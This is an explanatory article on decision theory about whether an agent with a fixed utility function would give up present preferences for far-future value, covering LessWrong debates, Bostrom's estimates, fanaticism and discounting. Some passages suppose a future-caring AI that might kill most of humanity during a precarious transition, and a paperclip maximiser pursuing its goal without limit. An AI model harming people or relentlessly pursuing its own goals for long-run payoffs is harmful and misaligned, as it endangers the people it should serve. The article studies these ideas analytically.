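# Would a superintelligent agent with a fixed utility function give up short-term preferences for long-run goals?

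## What is the claim, and where did the debate start?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between options, ought to choose. One dispute within it is over how much an agent should give up now for the sake of the future. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that an ideally rational agent would devote nearly all its resources to the far future, because nearly all the value it can affect lies there. On this view, a superintelligent machine would do so without backsliding the way people do. Others answer that the argument assumes an agent with one unchanging set of preferences, which people do not have and machines may not have either. The dispute took shape in the early 2010s in posts and comment threads on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, where people often used the same words for different claims.

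### Utility, and what "fixed" means

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome here is a whole course of events, today's part and next year's part together. Often the agent cannot be sure what will follow from a choice. It then multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the option's expected utility:

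EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

An expected utility maximiser takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose an agent has one free day. It can rest, or it can work on something that has a 0.6 probability of paying off next year.

| Option | Today | Next year | Utility of the whole | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | pleasant day (+10) | nothing (0) | 10 | 1 |
| Work, and it pays off | tiring day (−2) | large gain (+30) | 28 | 0.6 |
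| Work, and it fails | tiring day (−2) | nothing (0) | −2 | 0.4 |

Resting has an expected utility of 10. Working has an expected utility of 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × (−2) = 16, so the agent works. The utilities have no unit, and doubling all of them would not change any choice.

A fixed utility function stays the same over the agent's whole existence, whatever the agent learns or becomes. The agent's choices can still change when its beliefs do. If it finds out that the project has only a 0.3 chance of success, the expected utility of working falls to 7 and the agent rests. But if the agent worked all day and then, a year later, no longer cared about the gain, the 30 in the table would have become a 0, and the tiring day would have produced nothing that the later agent values. A fixed utility function rules out this kind of change, which is fairly common in people.

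An agent with a fixed utility function can still care about today. The agent in the table likes resting, and the sum includes the 10 it assigns to a day's rest. If it had assigned 20 instead, with the same beliefs, it would have rested, since 20 is more than 16. So the claim that such an agent would "sacrifice" its short-term preferences cannot mean that it acts against what it prefers, because its preferences include every entry in the table, short-term ones too.

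The word can mean that the function gives present comforts little weight. An agent that rated a day's rest at 1 would lose almost nothing by working. It can also mean that the agent values present comforts a good deal but gives them few resources, because a day's effort achieves more elsewhere. The agent in the table, which rates rest at 10, is of this second kind. Both agents work on the day in question, but they would behave differently in other circumstances. If each had a free day with only a minor chore to do, worth 5 in total, the agent that rates rest at 10 would rest and the other would do the chore.

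An agent with a fixed utility function doesn't need willpower to pursue a long-run goal. A person who skips a party to study has to resist an appetite, which is why it feels like a sacrifice. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes a different kind of machine, a "Golem Genie" that does override its old desires. The genie asks a person for a set of consistent moral principles and then enforces them until the end of time, whatever it wanted before. It gives up its old desires because new goals have replaced them, whereas an agent whose utility function was fixed from the start has no old desires to give up.

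### May, must and would

There are three separate questions here: whether such an agent *may* favour the far future, whether it *must*, and whether a real superintelligence *would*. An argument that answers one may not answer the others.

The permissive claim, that a rational agent may care about the far future as much as it likes, is easy to defend. In *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), PhilGoetz argued that standard assumptions about rational choice lead an agent to neglect the far future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied in the comments that rational agents "get to care about whatever the hell they want". On the usual understanding of utility he was right, since the theory covers how an agent should pursue what it values, but not what it should value. PhilGoetz largely conceded. He wrote that he had no firm basis for calling an agent irrational if it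 declared that it cared more about the universe in a thousand years than about the universe tomorrow, but he thought nobody was likely to build such an agent. He also reasonably asked why Yudkowsky had written a post on how rational agents should treat time if any treatment would do.

The freedom that Yudkowsky described allows an agent to care only about the year 3000, or only about this afternoon. Consistency requirements may rule out some ways of weighting time, but maximising expected utility does not by itself favour late outcomes over early ones.

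The claim that a rational agent must favour the future therefore needs further premises. Roughly, the agent must value a good thing next century as much as the same thing now, and must value each additional good thing fully however many there already are. The future must also hold far more good things than the present, and the agent's efforts must make a difference to them. Any of these premises can fail while the agent stays perfectly rational, so the claim holds only for agents with a particular kind of utility function.

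Predicting what a superintelligence would do requires facts about how people will build it. Muehlhauser and Helm use "superintelligence" in the common sense of a machine much smarter than the smartest human, and they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They argue that this ability gives no reason to expect a machine to be modest in pursuing its goals. For example, a machine that aims to maximise the number of paperclips will not at some point decide that it has made enough and rewrite its goals.

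That argument shows why an agent would be persistent, but an agent can be persistent without taking a long view. A machine whose goal was to have as many paperclips as possible by Friday could pursue it just as doggedly, with a horizon of only a few days. Muehlhauser and Helm assume a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs in the world, rather than the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. Whether real systems will fit that assumption is a separate question from what follows if they do.

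### The thread of 2011

LessWrong readers had argued about time preference before. Yudkowsky's post *Against Discount Rates* opposed giving outcomes less weight merely because they come later. A commenter replied that people at different times do want resources spent differently, and that the sensible response is to arrange deals between them.

On 15 May 2011, PhilGoetz posted about the worry that a rational maximiser of expected utility would neglect the future, the opposite of the concern that later made the debate famous among LessWrong readers. He calculated that if an agent discounts later value exponentially, that is, by the same factor for every step of delay, the value of the far future shrinks faster than expansion through space can increase it. He concluded that people might not want to hand the universe to such a maximiser. Readers responded badly. One commenter, gjm, complained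 that he had confused being a rationalist with being a maximiser who discounts exponentially, since a rational agent may discount that way but doesn't have to.

He raised the question about sacrifice in a note he added to the post *Rationalists don't care about the future*. Caring about the future is a problem too, he wrote, because the distant future then overwhelms any consideration about the present. He gave the example of an AI indifferent to the future, which might never expand into space but at least would not kill 90% of the people on Earth because they posed a threat during a precarious transition.

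A commenter called XiXiDu quoted the line about the present being overwhelmed and said he was still waiting for somebody to tackle it. "At what point are we going to enjoy life?" he asked. He was objecting to how people on the forum talked about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and transforms the world. They described a good singularity as a payoff, and some thought it rational to give money now to the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to bring one about. XiXiDu could not see why the giving would end there. By the same reasoning, he argued, people living in the resulting paradise ought to give their spare computing power to the ruling AI to help it overcome the heat death of the universe.

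The replies were short, and they contain most of the later positions in embryo:

- steven0461 offered "at some currently unknown point" as an answer, and added that a policy of putting enjoyment off for ever would be obviously irrational.
- timtyler saw little difficulty, because an agent has practical reasons to discount later outcomes even if it does not value them less.
- nazgulnarsil thought that the risk of dying settles how much to spend on pleasure and how much on staying alive.
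- Perplexed proposed giving up the single agent altogether and thinking of many agents who bargain.
- loqi denied that enjoying life and securing the future exclude each other.

Another commenter, Document, replied to this last point that they do compete if resources are finite and can go to either. An agent that could rest and work on the same day at no loss would not have to choose between the two options in the table above.

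### The remark about life after the singularity

The sharpest statement of the long view is a second-hand one in *Rationality versus Short Term Selves*, a LessWrong post by diegocaleiro, which he also listed in *Compiling my writings for Lesswrong and others*. The post was online by 20 February 2013, when he published a follow-up that linked to it. In it, he played devil's advocate for the children who fail the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get more. From reading the forum, he judged that the overwhelming majority there considered the long view the rational one.

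He then reported that a person from the circle around LessWrong and the Singularity Institute had told him that most of their expected utility lay after the singularity. This person therefore spent all their willpower on making a good singularity more likely, and professed to "care little about my current pre-singularity emotions". diegocaleiro asked whether this was an amazing feat of self-control or a sign of a broken idea of what a self is.

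The post doesn't name the speaker, and there is no other record of the conversation to check it against. The remark is also about a human being's own life and makes no prediction about machines. Its reasoning is compact but has a gap. Even if most of one's expected utility lies after some date, how to spend an hour depends on how much that hour can change after the date and before it. And even if every hour did more good when spent on the singularity, it would follow only that present emotions should get few resources, not that one should care little about them. The agent in the table, for example, gave up its day of rest but still valued rest at 10.

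Others probably shared the speaker's outlook. In the follow-up, *Calibrating against undetectable utilons and goal changing events*, diegocaleiro wrote that he had known more than ten people from LessWrong whose goals were almost entirely on the scale of a lifetime or longer. He said he was drawn to such goals himself, and gave one possible reason. He had never been good at comforting people who were sad or angry, and he suspected that his concern had moved to the far future because nobody there could look back at him and cry. He still granted that a longer-term orientation is generally more rational, and objected only that people plan as if they will keep their present goals for longer than they do.

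The essay *Mourning a life without AI* contains a similar calculation but a more hesitant response. The writer estimates their own expected lifespan in the billions of years because superintelligence might bring a utopia. They then imagine a button with a 60% chance of killing them and a 15% chance of sending them to such a utopia. Pressing it has enormous expected value, but the writer would be very scared to do it.

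diegocaleiro's own objection to the remark was that a person is many selves of different durations at once, and that a calculation made for the longest of them leaves out the short ones, which have the better claim to be "me". One commenter thought uncertainty a stronger objection, since the child has no guarantee that the experimenter will keep the promise. Another defended the long view by appeal to stable preferences. A child who leaves all the homework to the end of the holiday ends up wishing that the earlier child had chosen otherwise, and somebody whose preferences shift like that cannot plan. diegocaleiro accepted the reasoning but not its starting point, because planning is only worth having for somebody who needs commitments, and an enlightened Buddhist monk might not.

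diegocaleiro ended the post by imagining a superintelligence that has the correct goals but spends all day snacking and browsing the machine equivalent of a humour site, because it cares too much for its short-term selves. A commenter objected that this improperly anthropomorphised something whose mathematics people could presumably write down. diegocaleiro was willing to drop the example and have readers take the post as being about humans only. But he still worried that an AI might have no short-term selves of its own and yet have to work out what people want, and would then find the conflict between short-term and long-term preferences in them.

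## When does the far future outweigh the present?

Spelled out in full, the argument that a rational agent must favour the far future has five premises:

1. Value adds up over time, so two good years are worth twice as much as one.
2. A good year counts the same whenever it happens.
3. The future could be vast, with far more good years in it than the present has.
4. Effort made now changes the probability that this vast future comes about.
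5. Utility rises in proportion to resources. An agent with a thousand times as much matter and energy gets a thousand times as much utility from it.

If all five hold, the choice comes down to one comparison. Let V be the value of the vast future and Δp the amount by which one unit of effort raises its probability. Let u be the utility that the same unit would produce if the agent spent it on the present. The agent should invest the unit in the future if

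Δp × V > u

Suppose V = 10¹⁵ good years, where a good year is one year of a good life for one person. Ten billion people living well for 100,000 years would have that many. Let the unit of effort be a donation that could either give someone alive today one more good year (u = 1) or raise the probability of the vast future by one in a trillion (Δp = 10⁻¹²). Then Δp × V = 1,000, so donating toward the future would produce 1,000 times as many expected good years. It would produce more than helping someone today for any Δp above 10⁻¹⁵.

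The same comparison works for small stakes. A commenter on *Rationality versus Short Term Selves* applied it to the marshmallow test. If one marshmallow is certain and the chance of getting two by waiting is below 50%, the child is better off eating the one.

If the inequality holds for one unit of effort and every later unit has the same Δp, the agent spends everything on the future. In practice Δp would fall as the most useful work ran out. It has to fall eventually because no probability can exceed 1, so at most a trillion units could each add one in a trillion. The agent stops investing in the future when another unit would add less than 10⁻¹⁵, and it spends whatever is left on the present. It therefore gives up everything for the future only if its resources run out before Δp falls that low.

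### Bostrom's estimates

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives the accessible universe could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, to have about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. That gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

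For readers who doubt that a computer could host a life, Bostrom gave a more cautious figure of ten billion biological humans per star. A settled supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion potential lives. One century of such a supercluster would still contain 10²⁵ good years, ten billion times the V in the example above.

It might seem to follow that everybody should hurry. Bostrom concluded instead that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. Gaining one percentage point in the probability of ever settling the supercluster is worth a delay of over ten million years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million. (Many later writers use his phrase for the loss that extinction would cause, although he meant the cost of delay,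 as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* points out.)

Bostrom thought the conclusion would hold even if only some significant part of what is good adds up without limit, and even if later value is discounted somewhat. But all his figures are estimates of V. He didn't estimate Δp, and claimed only that if people's actions have even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement, that effect outweighs any effect on its timing. Someone who can't tell whether their work raises or lowers the probability has an expected Δp of about zero, which no value of V can make up for.

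The answer also depends on whose good years the agent counts. Bostrom considered the view that we owe nothing to people who might never exist. On that view, if nobody alive today will live to see the settled galaxies, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people (the population when he wrote), or 2.4 × 10¹¹ good years in total. With the Δp from the example, the donation is then worth 0.24 good years, and the present outweighs the far future. Bostrom added that people now alive might survive to benefit, through a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing, and that putting the chance below about 1% would be overconfident. V could then be enormous again, but only if each of those people could keep benefiting from more and more resources.

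### A ceiling on utility

Suppose the agent's utility cannot exceed 100. The 10¹⁵ good years are just as likely as before, but V, their value to the agent, is now at most 100 instead of 10¹⁵. The donation is then worth at most 10⁻¹² × 100 = 10⁻¹⁰, and the present outweighs it by at least ten billion to one.

The usual argument for such a ceiling comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and an agent without a ceiling would give up any finite sum to play. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) recounts Karl Menger's argument that only an upper limit on utility resolves the paradox. It also mentions a physiological reason for a limit in people, which is that neurons can fire only so fast. It then reports the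 objection that any particular limit is subjective, and that some people seem to want more money however much they have. This is a good objection to a single ceiling for everybody, but it has less force here because an agent's utility function can have any ceiling or none.

However, as *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes, an agent with a ceiling on its utility can't hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many there are already. The paper instead gives the gamble an infinite expected value in a number system where infinities come in different sizes, so a half chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain. This lets agents without a ceiling value such gambles consistently, but it doesn't make them any less willing to sacrifice the present.

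How strongly a ceiling on utility favours the present depends on Δp. With a ceiling of 100 and u = 1, the agent is indifferent between the present and the future when a unit of effort raises the probability by one percentage point. An ordinary donor's effort raises it by far less. A superintelligence that could largely decide whether civilisation spreads to other stars might well exceed that threshold, and it would then invest in the future despite its ceiling.

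The effect of a ceiling also depends on what it applies to. In an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a ceiling on the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that everything Earth's descendants could ever do would change its total value only slightly. Over a change that small, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line. The ceiling then reduces the value of one good year today and of 10¹⁵ good years later by the same factor, so the ratio is 1,000 to 1 again.

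To protect the present, the ceiling has to apply to something smaller, such as the value of the agent's own life or the difference it makes to the world. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a ceiling on the difference an agent makes is implausible, because an agent with that ceiling can prefer option A to option B even when B gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. That is a serious fault in a moral theory, but an agent that cares only about its own life can have a ceiling on the value of that life without making this mistake.

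### Diminishing returns

An agent can also have a utility function with no ceiling and still get less from each further unit it spends on the present. The first meal of the day matters more than the fifth. Let c be the share of its resources that the agent spends now, and let B be the value of putting everything into the future. Suppose it maximises

√c + B(1 − c)

The agent values present spending by its square root, so each additional unit adds less value than the last, while each unit of future spending adds B. At the best split, shifting a little spending from one to the other gains nothing, so the marginal value of present spending, 1/(2√c), must equal B. This gives c = 1/(4B²). If the agent instead values present spending by its logarithm, ln c, the same reasoning gives c = 1/B.

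| Value of the future (B) | Present share with √c | Present share with ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0025% | 1% |

The present share never reaches zero with either curve, because the first small amount of present spending is worth more per unit than any future spending. But when B is 100, the present share under one curve is 400 times the share under the other. We therefore can't estimate how much an agent would keep for the present without knowing how quickly its enjoyment of each extra unit falls as spending rises.

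A share of 0.0025% may still be ample. If the agent controlled the Sun's whole output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, that share would be several hundred million times the power that humanity uses today. But this assumes that enjoyment depends on the *share* of resources spent. If it depends on the amount, and each unit saved has a fixed value b, the agent maximizes √x + b(R − x), where R is everything it owns and x is what it spends now. The best x is 1/(4b²), whatever R is, so an agent that owned a galaxy would spend no more on the present than one that owned a single star.

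People probably do have diminishing returns like these. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money. He also thought that future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by lengthening lives and enlarging minds, and that the returns to those need not fall so sharply. For a machine whose only goal is paperclips, the hundredth paperclip may count exactly as much as the first. Its present term is then c rather than √c, and it spends nothing on present paperclips as soon as B exceeds 1.

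### The risk of losing the future

The example based V on a future of 100,000 years for ten billion people. Its expected length depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per period that the future the agent is saving for will be lost, for instance through extinction. If the hazard rate is a constant r, the probability of surviving t periods is (1 − r)ᵗ, and the expected length of the future is about 1/r periods.

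| Hazard rate per year | Expected future | V with ten billion people | Δp × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 10¹² good years | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 10¹³ good years | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 10¹⁵ good years | 1,000 |

A civilisation that could physically last for billions of years may still have an expected future of a few centuries. A shorter expected future also reduces the delay that Bostrom's argument would justify for a given gain in safety. If the expected future is 100,000 years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of only 1,000 years.

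A constant hazard rate also limits what an agent can gain by making the world safer. Suppose it removes all of this year's risk but can't affect later years. Let v be the value of one year. Without the effort, the world would have a probability r of losing an expected future worth v/r, including this year. The effort therefore gains r × v/r = v, or one year's value, whatever r is. A higher hazard rate gives the agent more risk to remove but leaves less future to save. This weakens the argument that the far future deserves priority *because* present risks are high. If the risks stay high forever, removing one year's risk saves ten billion good years, which is a large gain but only a hundred-thousandth of the 10¹⁵ in the example.

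One reply is that the danger may be temporary. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year for the next century and then drops to one in ten million a year. Removing this year's risk would then gain about 4 × 10¹⁴ good years, instead of the 10¹⁰ it would gain if the rate stayed at 1%. Many people who expect a singularity believe something like this, because they think a well-designed superintelligence would end the dangerous period. But nearly all the gain comes from the low risk after the drop, so this belief needs its own defence.

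The population may also grow. If a civilisation expands in every direction at a steady speed, and its population grows in proportion to the volume it fills, the population increases with the cube of time. The expected total is then proportional to 6/r⁴ rather than 1/r, which is vastly larger when r is small, but still finite. PhilGoetz's calculation about exponential discounting has the same structure, but uses a discount rate where this one uses the hazard rate. Spreading out would probably lower the hazard rate too, since a disaster on one planet would leave the others unharmed.

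The strongest reply is that the agent may be uncertain about r. Suppose it is 99% confident that the hazard rate will stay at 1% a year, and gives a 1% probability to a rate of one in ten million a year. Its expected future is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 years, or about 100,000 years, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. Even a quite pessimistic agent can therefore get back to the original V if it is willing to let an improbable case dominate its choice.

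People also face the risk that their goals will change, which an agent with a fixed utility function does not. In *Calibrating Against Undetectable Utilons and Goal Changing Events (part1)*, diegocaleiro reported that his motivation changed direction about every three months for some kinds of things and every six to eight months for others. If he stops wanting a future, his earlier self loses it almost as surely as if it never arrived.

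### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom gave an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives only a 1% chance of being correct. He wrote that even then, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he claimed.) Christian Tarsney quotes the passage in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) and points out that the reasoning seems to hold even if the probability of success is around 10⁻³⁰. An agent that followed it would pass up enormous good now for something that will almost certainly not happen.

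*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives a starker case. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would buy bednets and certainly save one person from malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Even if that chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research would have the higher expected value. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. He accepts this view, which few philosophers do. Even Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, rate fanaticism among the strongest objections to their position, according to the forum post *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*.

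The best argument for letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh a near-certain smaller one is a series of trades. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years at 0.999², then 1,000 years at 0.999³. Each swap looks worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the remaining probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but works with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and the person dies that night.

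There are only three ways to respond. Someone who accepts every swap, and so ends up with the final ticket, is fanatical (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless"). Someone who refuses a swap at some point is timid, because no increase in the prize, however large, would persuade them to accept a slightly smaller chance of winning. Someone who approves each swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first does not have a consistent ranking of the tickets. An expected utility maximiser must have a consistent ranking, so it is either timid or fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas show that it is timid if its utility has a ceiling and fanatical if it does not. The agent above, whose ceiling of 100 kept the far future from outweighing the present, would therefore refuse one of the devil's swaps.

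Timidity has strange consequences. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring somebody very close to their ceiling, and they must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person may choose the first to avoid the extra second of misery. And if the ceiling is on the value of the whole world, the importance of helping people here can depend on how much good has already happened in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt.

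Fanaticism has problems at least as bad. Someone whose utility has no upper limit prefers the St Petersburg gamble to each of its possible results, so whatever they win, they would rather swap it for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic faces a version of this problem, even one who does not maximise expected utility. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

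The agent can't simply ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, because any outcome can be divided into finer ones until each falls below it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by having the agent set aside the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. But any threshold produces odd choices close to it. A prospect of creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would rank no higher than a prospect of creating one life with a probability just above it. The result also depends on how people divide up the work, since a donation that adds one in a trillion to the probability of a good outcome might fall below the threshold, while a million such donations together would not.

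Tarsney's alternative to maximising expected value rules out only options that are stochastically dominated. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. In the malaria case, taken by itself, neither option dominates, because the bednets give the better chance of saving at least one life and the research gives the only chance of an astronomical amount of value. The rule therefore permits a donor to make a sacrifice for the far future but does not require it. However, *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism across the board conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences should not run in circles.

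Wilkinson replies to those who find fanaticism absurd that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about unlikely outcomes, but it doesn't show that the fanatical answer is correct at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He also considers Bradley Monton's argument that maximising expected value works out well only over many repetitions, and that a person lives once. Wilkinson allows that this has some force when people choose for themselves. He thinks it has less force in morality, because many agents make many separate gambles and some will succeed. But this requires the gambles to be independent, and a million people who all work for the same singularity are taking a single gamble, so if it fails they all lose.

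### Enjoyment that serves the long run

For people, spending on the present often helps the future, though the discussion so far has treated it as a loss. Somebody who never rests works badly and may give up. diegocaleiro advised splitting long projects into pieces that each give enough emotional feedback to keep one motivated until the end. His example was the career of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts and fiction were valuable to readers long before the project they served was finished.

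An agent that cares only about the future can still spend a large share of its time resting. Suppose the useful work it does is c^¼ × (1 − c), where c is the share of its time spent resting. It achieves nothing if it never rests or if it only rests. It does the most work when it rests one fifth of the time, even though it places no value on rest itself.

This doesn't quite answer XiXiDu's question about when people will enjoy life, because an agent of this kind rests only as much as its work requires. It would take a pill instead of a day off if the pill had the same effect on its work. The amount of rest required also depends on the agent. If the exponent is a instead of ¼, the best share of time to spend resting is a/(1 + a). For a machine that works equally well without rest, a is zero, so the best share is also zero.

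## May a rational agent care less about later times?

The argument for the far future depends on the assumption that a good year counts the same whenever it happens. An agent can instead give later years less weight. If it does so only because they come later, and not because of risk or lost opportunity, philosophers and economists call this pure time preference.

The simplest way to build this into a utility function is exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome by the same discount factor, usually a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95 a year, a good year that starts a decade from now counts 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, times as much as one that starts today. If the 10¹⁵ good years in the earlier example all arrived a thousand years from now, they would be worth less than two seconds of good life today.

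### How far ahead an exponential discounter looks

PhilGoetz based his claim that exponential discounting outweighs expansion through space on a simple model. He imagined a civilisation that starts at the centre of the galaxy, expands at the speed of light, and gets value each year in proportion to the number of stars it holds. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc of a hundred billion stars, so that after t years the civilisation holds about 120t² of them. (The stars thin out towards the edge, which hardly matters for the first thousand years.) The weight of a year halves every ten years. Leaving out the constant 120, the value of the whole future from t = 0 onwards is

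∫ t² × 2^(−t/10) dt = 2/a³ ≈ 6,006, where a = (ln 2)/10

The first ten years contribute about 200 of the total value, or 3.3%, and everything after them contributes 5,805. PhilGoetz swapped the two figures and concluded that everything after the first ten years made up only 3.3% of the total.

| Period | Share of total value |
|---|---|
| First 10 years | 3.3% |
| First 39 years | 50% |
| First 100 years | 97% |
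| First 121 years | 99% |

A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, got the right figure at the time, but PhilGoetz objected that if the weight halves every ten years, half the value should come in the first ten. That would be true if the civilisation held the same number of stars every year. In his model, it has nine times as many stars in year 30 as in year 10, at a quarter of the weight, so year 30 contributes 2.25 times as much value as year 10.

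His conclusion still holds in a weaker form. The agent looks ahead about a century instead of a decade, which is longer than most people plan for but very short on the scale of a galaxy. By the time 99% of the value has arrived, the civilisation has reached fewer than two million of the hundred billion stars. If it died out in the year 500, it would lose less than a trillionth of the total value. Half the value arrives within about four halving times and 99% within about twelve, so a slower discount would lengthen these times in proportion. An agent whose weights halved every thousand years would therefore care almost entirely about the next 12,000 years or so.

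PhilGoetz also considered minds that run 100 times faster and discount by the time they experience. The first ten calendar years would then feel like a thousand and contain all but 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total value. This figure is right, but one commenter noticed an odd consequence of the assumption. Someone who discounts by experienced time could go into cold storage while others settle the galaxy, then wake up to a settled galaxy whose value is not discounted for the wait.

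Exponential discounting does eventually outweigh growth at any fixed power of t, but it may not outweigh exponential growth, an exception that PhilGoetz added and credited to Carl Shulman. If value could double every nine years forever, each decade would count for more than the one before, and the total would be infinite. So even an agent with a steep discount might serve the far future if it gave some small probability to a loophole in physics that allowed such growth, and let that case dominate its choice.

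### Why the shape of the discount matters

When readers objected that a rational agent need not discount exponentially, PhilGoetz answered that every other kind of discounting is provably inconsistent. He was referring to a result about time consistency that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. An agent is time-consistent if it still judges its original plan best when the later steps arrive, provided it has learned nothing new.

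People often fail this test. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives this example and mentions hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones, as one possible explanation. A common formula divides the value of a reward by 1 + κ × delay, where a larger κ means less patience. The table compares κ = 0.2 per day with an exponential discount factor of 0.95 per day.

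| Days until the $100 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 a day later | Exponential: $100 | Exponential: $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 104.5 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the $110, becomes indifferent five days before the first payment, and then prefers the $100. The exponential discounter prefers the $110 throughout, because each day that passes raises both values by the same proportion. A less patient exponential discounter, with a discount factor of 0.8, would prefer the $100 throughout.

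Strotz showed that if the weight of an outcome depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that is time-consistent. Let d(n) be the weight of a reward n days away. Today the agent compares rewards that are n and n + 1 days away by the ratio d(n + 1)/d(n). After n days have passed, it compares the same two rewards by the ratio d(1)/d(0). If it is never to change its mind, these ratios must be equal for every n, so each extra day must multiply the weight by the same factor. (The factor can be 1, so an agent that doesn't discount at all is also consistent.)

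An agent with time-inconsistent preferences can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, which is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At every step it prefers to wait once more, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.95 would wait three steps and collect a reward worth 4/5.

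An agent that knows it will change its mind can do better by treating its later selves as other players in a game. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward it values at 8 immediately, or go on to a fork where it currently values one branch at 9 and the other at 5. Its later self will choose at the fork and will prefer the branch the agent now values at 5, so the agent should take the 8. This approach doesn't always settle what to do, since some of these games have several solutions with different payoffs. Lattimore and Hutter regard that as one more reason to avoid inconsistent discounting, but they also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, can do only a little harm.

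### Weights tied to dates

Strotz's result covers only agents whose weights depend on delay. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that an agent is time-consistent if and only if the weights it uses later are its original weights for the remaining dates, all multiplied by the same constant. Weights attached to calendar dates always satisfy this, however they vary from date to date. For example, an agent could count every year up to 2100 fully and every later year at zero, and its weights would never make it change its mind. An agent that always counted only the next 75 years would change its mind, because it would keep starting to count years it had previously ignored.

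An agent with a fixed utility function behaves like the first of these, because only new information can change which plan it ranks best. The hyperbolic discounter in the table ranks the same two courses of events differently on different days, so it doesn't have a fixed utility function. As some of his commenters pointed out, PhilGoetz was therefore wrong to think that a consistent agent that discounts must discount exponentially.

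How far ahead an agent looks depends heavily on the shape of its discount function. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures this by the effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining future carries only half of the total weight. For an exponential discounter with factor γ, the horizon stays constant at ln 2 / ln(1/γ). If the weights fall as a power of the date, it grows in proportion to the agent's age.

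| Weight of step k | Horizon at age 10 | Horizon at age 100 | Horizon at age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95ᵏ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/k^1.5 | about 30 | about 300 | about 3,000 |

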